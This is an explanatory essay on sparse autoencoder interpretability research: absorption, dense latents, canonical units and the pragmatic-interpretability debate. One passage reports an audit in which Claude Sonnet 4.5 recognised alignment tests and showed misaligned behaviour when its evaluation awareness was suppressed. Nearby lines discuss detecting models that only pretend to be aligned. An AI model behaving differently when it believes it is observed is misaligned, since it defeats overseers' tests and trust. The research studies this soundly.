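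Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy, such as dogs and their breeds, into exclusive categories. Splitting gives every breed its own latent, while absorption keeps a dog latent that fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent. The absence of an SAE latent that fires on all dogs is therefore little evidence that the model lacks a general concept of dogs.

A related condition covers concepts that have no latent, and it implies feature hedging. For example, if labradors have no latent of their own, a dog latent takes on some of the labrador direction.

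Dorrell's results don't settle whether the model has a definite "dog" direction. They do show that optimising the same loss more thoroughly cannot recover one from such a hierarchy. That would require a different objective, as in Matryoshka SAEs.

### Very wide dictionaries

With unlimited latents, the best dictionary never needs to combine two latents with different directions to reconstruct an activation. A single latent pointing in the activation's direction can do it equally well with a lower penalty, as in the "red triangle" example.

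The number of latents needed then depends on the shape of the data. The SAE needs one latent for each ray from the decoder bias that passes through an activation, except that activations within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need none. Further latents don't lower the loss. When $\lambda$ is small, the best position for the bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

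Activations from different contexts will rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so an SAE trained on a language model could need almost as many latents as there are tokens in the training data. Latents would keep splitting until the SAE reached that number, without settling on a natural list of concepts. Real SAEs are far from this limit. Dorrell's argument that every local minimum is also a global one requires up to $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations, or about 500 billion for a million activations.

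### Real SAEs on familiar and unfamiliar data

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text from the same source as the training data, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Dorrell also checked groups of up to 100 latents and found no violations.

Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers, where it was never meant to work:

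| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Violations generally increased with distance from the training layer, though layer 10 had only three despite having the worst reconstruction. Unfamiliar text had a similar effect, with violating pairs appearing on French and German Wikipedia and computer code but not on English Wikipedia. One latent normally fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires so widely that some grammar latents never fire without it, which creates a parent-child relationship that wasn't in the training data.

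These results fit the theory, but the test is easy to pass. If a latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, always at the same strength, its average activation is 1/200 of that strength. A single firing at 1/100 of the usual strength while the other latent is off would then satisfy the condition at any angle. The pairwise test therefore mainly detects perfect nesting, and a pair with nearly complete absorption, or nearly none, could pass.

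The violations also come from few latents. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs share a parent that fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a text. The test takes little compute and can flag an SAE that doesn't suit the data, but it is weak evidence of how distorted the latents are on familiar text.

A well-optimised L1 SAE that kept many strictly nested pairs on its own training data would be strong evidence against the theory. If the broader claim is right and the objective causes the oddities, changing the objective should change them. If SAEs trained with objectives that reward general latents still had the same gaps in the same places, the gaps would more likely be in the model.

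### No single correct set of units

After their stitching and meta-SAE experiments, Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether models have canonical units, meaning a unique, complete and atomic set. Smith and colleagues had a similar doubt about "true concepts".

The best argument that there is no single undistorted concept to recover doesn't depend on the failures of SAEs. A position on a map can be described exactly in terms of north and east, or in terms of north-east and south-east, and neither description is the real one. Similarly, later layers of a model compute thousands of different weighted sums of an activation, and these needn't reduce to one short list of concepts. A curved concept such as the weekday circle can have several equally good sets of latents.

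Hierarchies make it harder to say what a complete list would contain. "Dog" and "labrador" both seem to belong on it, but a labrador latent that includes the dog direction isn't atomic. Someone who believes in definite directions could reply that the atomic unit is whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs, which is reasonable only if the model uses that distinction separately.

Dorrell's theory weakens the evidence from Leask and colleagues that models have no canonical units. An SAE trained on synthetic data can learn composite latents even though a list of true features exists, so we should expect larger SAEs to keep splitting and combining concepts whether or not the model has canonical units. The experiments by Leask and colleagues are good evidence that making SAEs wider won't find these units, but weak evidence that the units don't exist.

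Agreement between methods with very different objectives would count against this view. For example, a method that decomposes the model's weights might find the same units as one that decomposes its activations. Those units would also have to predict the effects of new interventions better than other combinations of the same directions. Agreement between SAEs with different seeds wouldn't be enough, because they share an objective.

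### Judging latents by use

Smith and colleagues argue that interpretability can be useful without recovering a model's true concepts. An approximate account might be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a model that is only pretending to be aligned. They reasoned that if SAEs are going to help with such ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They used the harmful-intent probes to test this, and the probes' failure contributed to their decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

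*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a later post from the same Google DeepMind team, turns this into a general method. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. The team thinks it learned too little in 2024 from improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Zero error would be valuable, but nobody knew how a small reduction would affect anything they wanted to do.

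The post's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved perfectly in existing alignment tests but often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAE latents were no better for this purpose than simple steering. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

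A detector can also score well on a task without capturing the intended concept. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. A US cities latent that misses Detroit could pass any test that doesn't include Detroit, so we still need to look for gaps when we judge latents by their performance on a task.

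One critic commented on the post that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability must beat simpler methods on every task, only work that improves the score will survive, even if it explains nothing. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks too many already do.

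The pragmatic view would be less convincing if latents chosen for their performance on proxy tasks kept failing on later models or new data, while latents chosen for faithfulness kept working. Nobody has run that comparison over several generations of models.

### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for one kind of task than another. SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods on tasks that begin with a chosen concept, such as detecting it, steering towards it or removing it from a model. In one study the paper cites, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAE latents did, and prompting and finetuning were both better for steering.

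SAEs have done better when researchers use them to find out which concepts matter, such as what makes people click on a headline. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives they tried, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

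In another example, a model wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote that line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported this explanation. The researchers used a method related to the SAE, but Peng and colleagues group such methods with SAEs.

Missed cases do less harm in this kind of work. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines are questions, with a click rate of 6%, compared with 4% for the rest. A latent that fires on only 60% of the questions, and on nothing else, would be a poor detector. But the headlines on which it fires would still have a click rate 1.9 percentage points higher than the others, close to the true difference of 2 points. A researcher who noticed this gap could then label all the headlines and check the hypothesis without using the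 latent again.

Other distortions remain a problem. If the "rabbit" latent had fired on every animal, it couldn't have shown that the model was planning that particular word. Checking the hypotheses can expose false ones, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent, because that concept never appears in the results.

The DeepMind team similarly considers SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset when there is already a clear concept to study. Still, Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results it explains, and they acknowledge some positive results with known concepts. The distinction would be weaker if SAEs regularly beat good baselines on known concepts, or if simpler methods matched SAEs at discovery. There is already a little evidence that simpler methods can do this, since dense probes could find some of the dataset faults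 that SAEs revealed.

### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Latents are supposed to fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were training artefacts, and some added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion as follows:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
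2. They removed the part of every activation that lay in the space spanned by those latents' directions.
3. They trained a new SAE on what remained.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of ordinary latents.

Removing the dense latents' space left the new SAE with virtually no dense latents, but removing the ordinary latents' space didn't have this effect. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't eliminate the dense latents either, because their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

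Dense latents therefore depend on something in the model's activations. The experiment doesn't show that each one represents a concept, because meaningless variation along the same directions could produce the same result. The control also matched the number of latents but not how much of the activation they accounted for.

Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens had a near-opposite partner. For each latent, Sun and colleagues multiplied its encoder and decoder similarities to each other latent and took the highest product. A score near 1 could mean a duplicate or an opposite, but the high scores came from opposites, and most were above 0.9.

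Dorrell's theory explains the pairs. Suppose a model represents a quantity along one line, with values on both sides of the typical one. Latents can't have negative activations, so the SAE needs one latent for each side. A line has only two directions, so a third latent is never useful, even if there is a separate cluster of extreme values. When $\lambda$ is small, one latent is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. In a pair like this, the SAE's objective has split one quantity into two latents, so someone who labelled them separately would see two concepts where the model may have a single scale.

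Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense latents represent, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs:

| Type | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | 21 latents, a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 |
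| Null space | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a text | Steering changes the topic |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | One opposite pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The null-space latents are hard to interpret from the text on which they fire, but some have a clear function. Ablating one pair changed how spread out the model's next-token predictions were, but had much less effect when the researchers froze the scaling step that normalises the activation. The model therefore seems to use their direction to adjust its confidence. Other null-space latents had negligible effects.

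The context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one fixed meaning. A pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with a latent pushed the model's writing towards the topic that latent had marked in that text. A language model judging the results for this pair found 4% unclear when it had examples from the same text, but 71% when the examples came from other texts. The direction may mark whatever topic is active, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it represents an abstract property that is difficult to name.

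They explained less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. The SAE may also divide the real signals incorrectly, because dense latents fire together so often that many combinations of their directions could reconstruct the same activations. It might find the right space but the wrong directions within it, which would support the idea that better training could still recover an undistorted concept. But if no choice of directions made the effects of interventions easier to separate, that would be evidence that there is no correct set.

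How researchers score SAEs can also affect whether they keep these latents. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual average interpretability score barely drops when an SAE has a few very active but unclear latents, and explore weighting the score by how often each latent fires. The layer 25 SAE has about 105 dense latents, so on average at least ten of them are active on each token. Removing them could greatly improve the SAE's weighted score, even though at least one pair affects the model's confidence.
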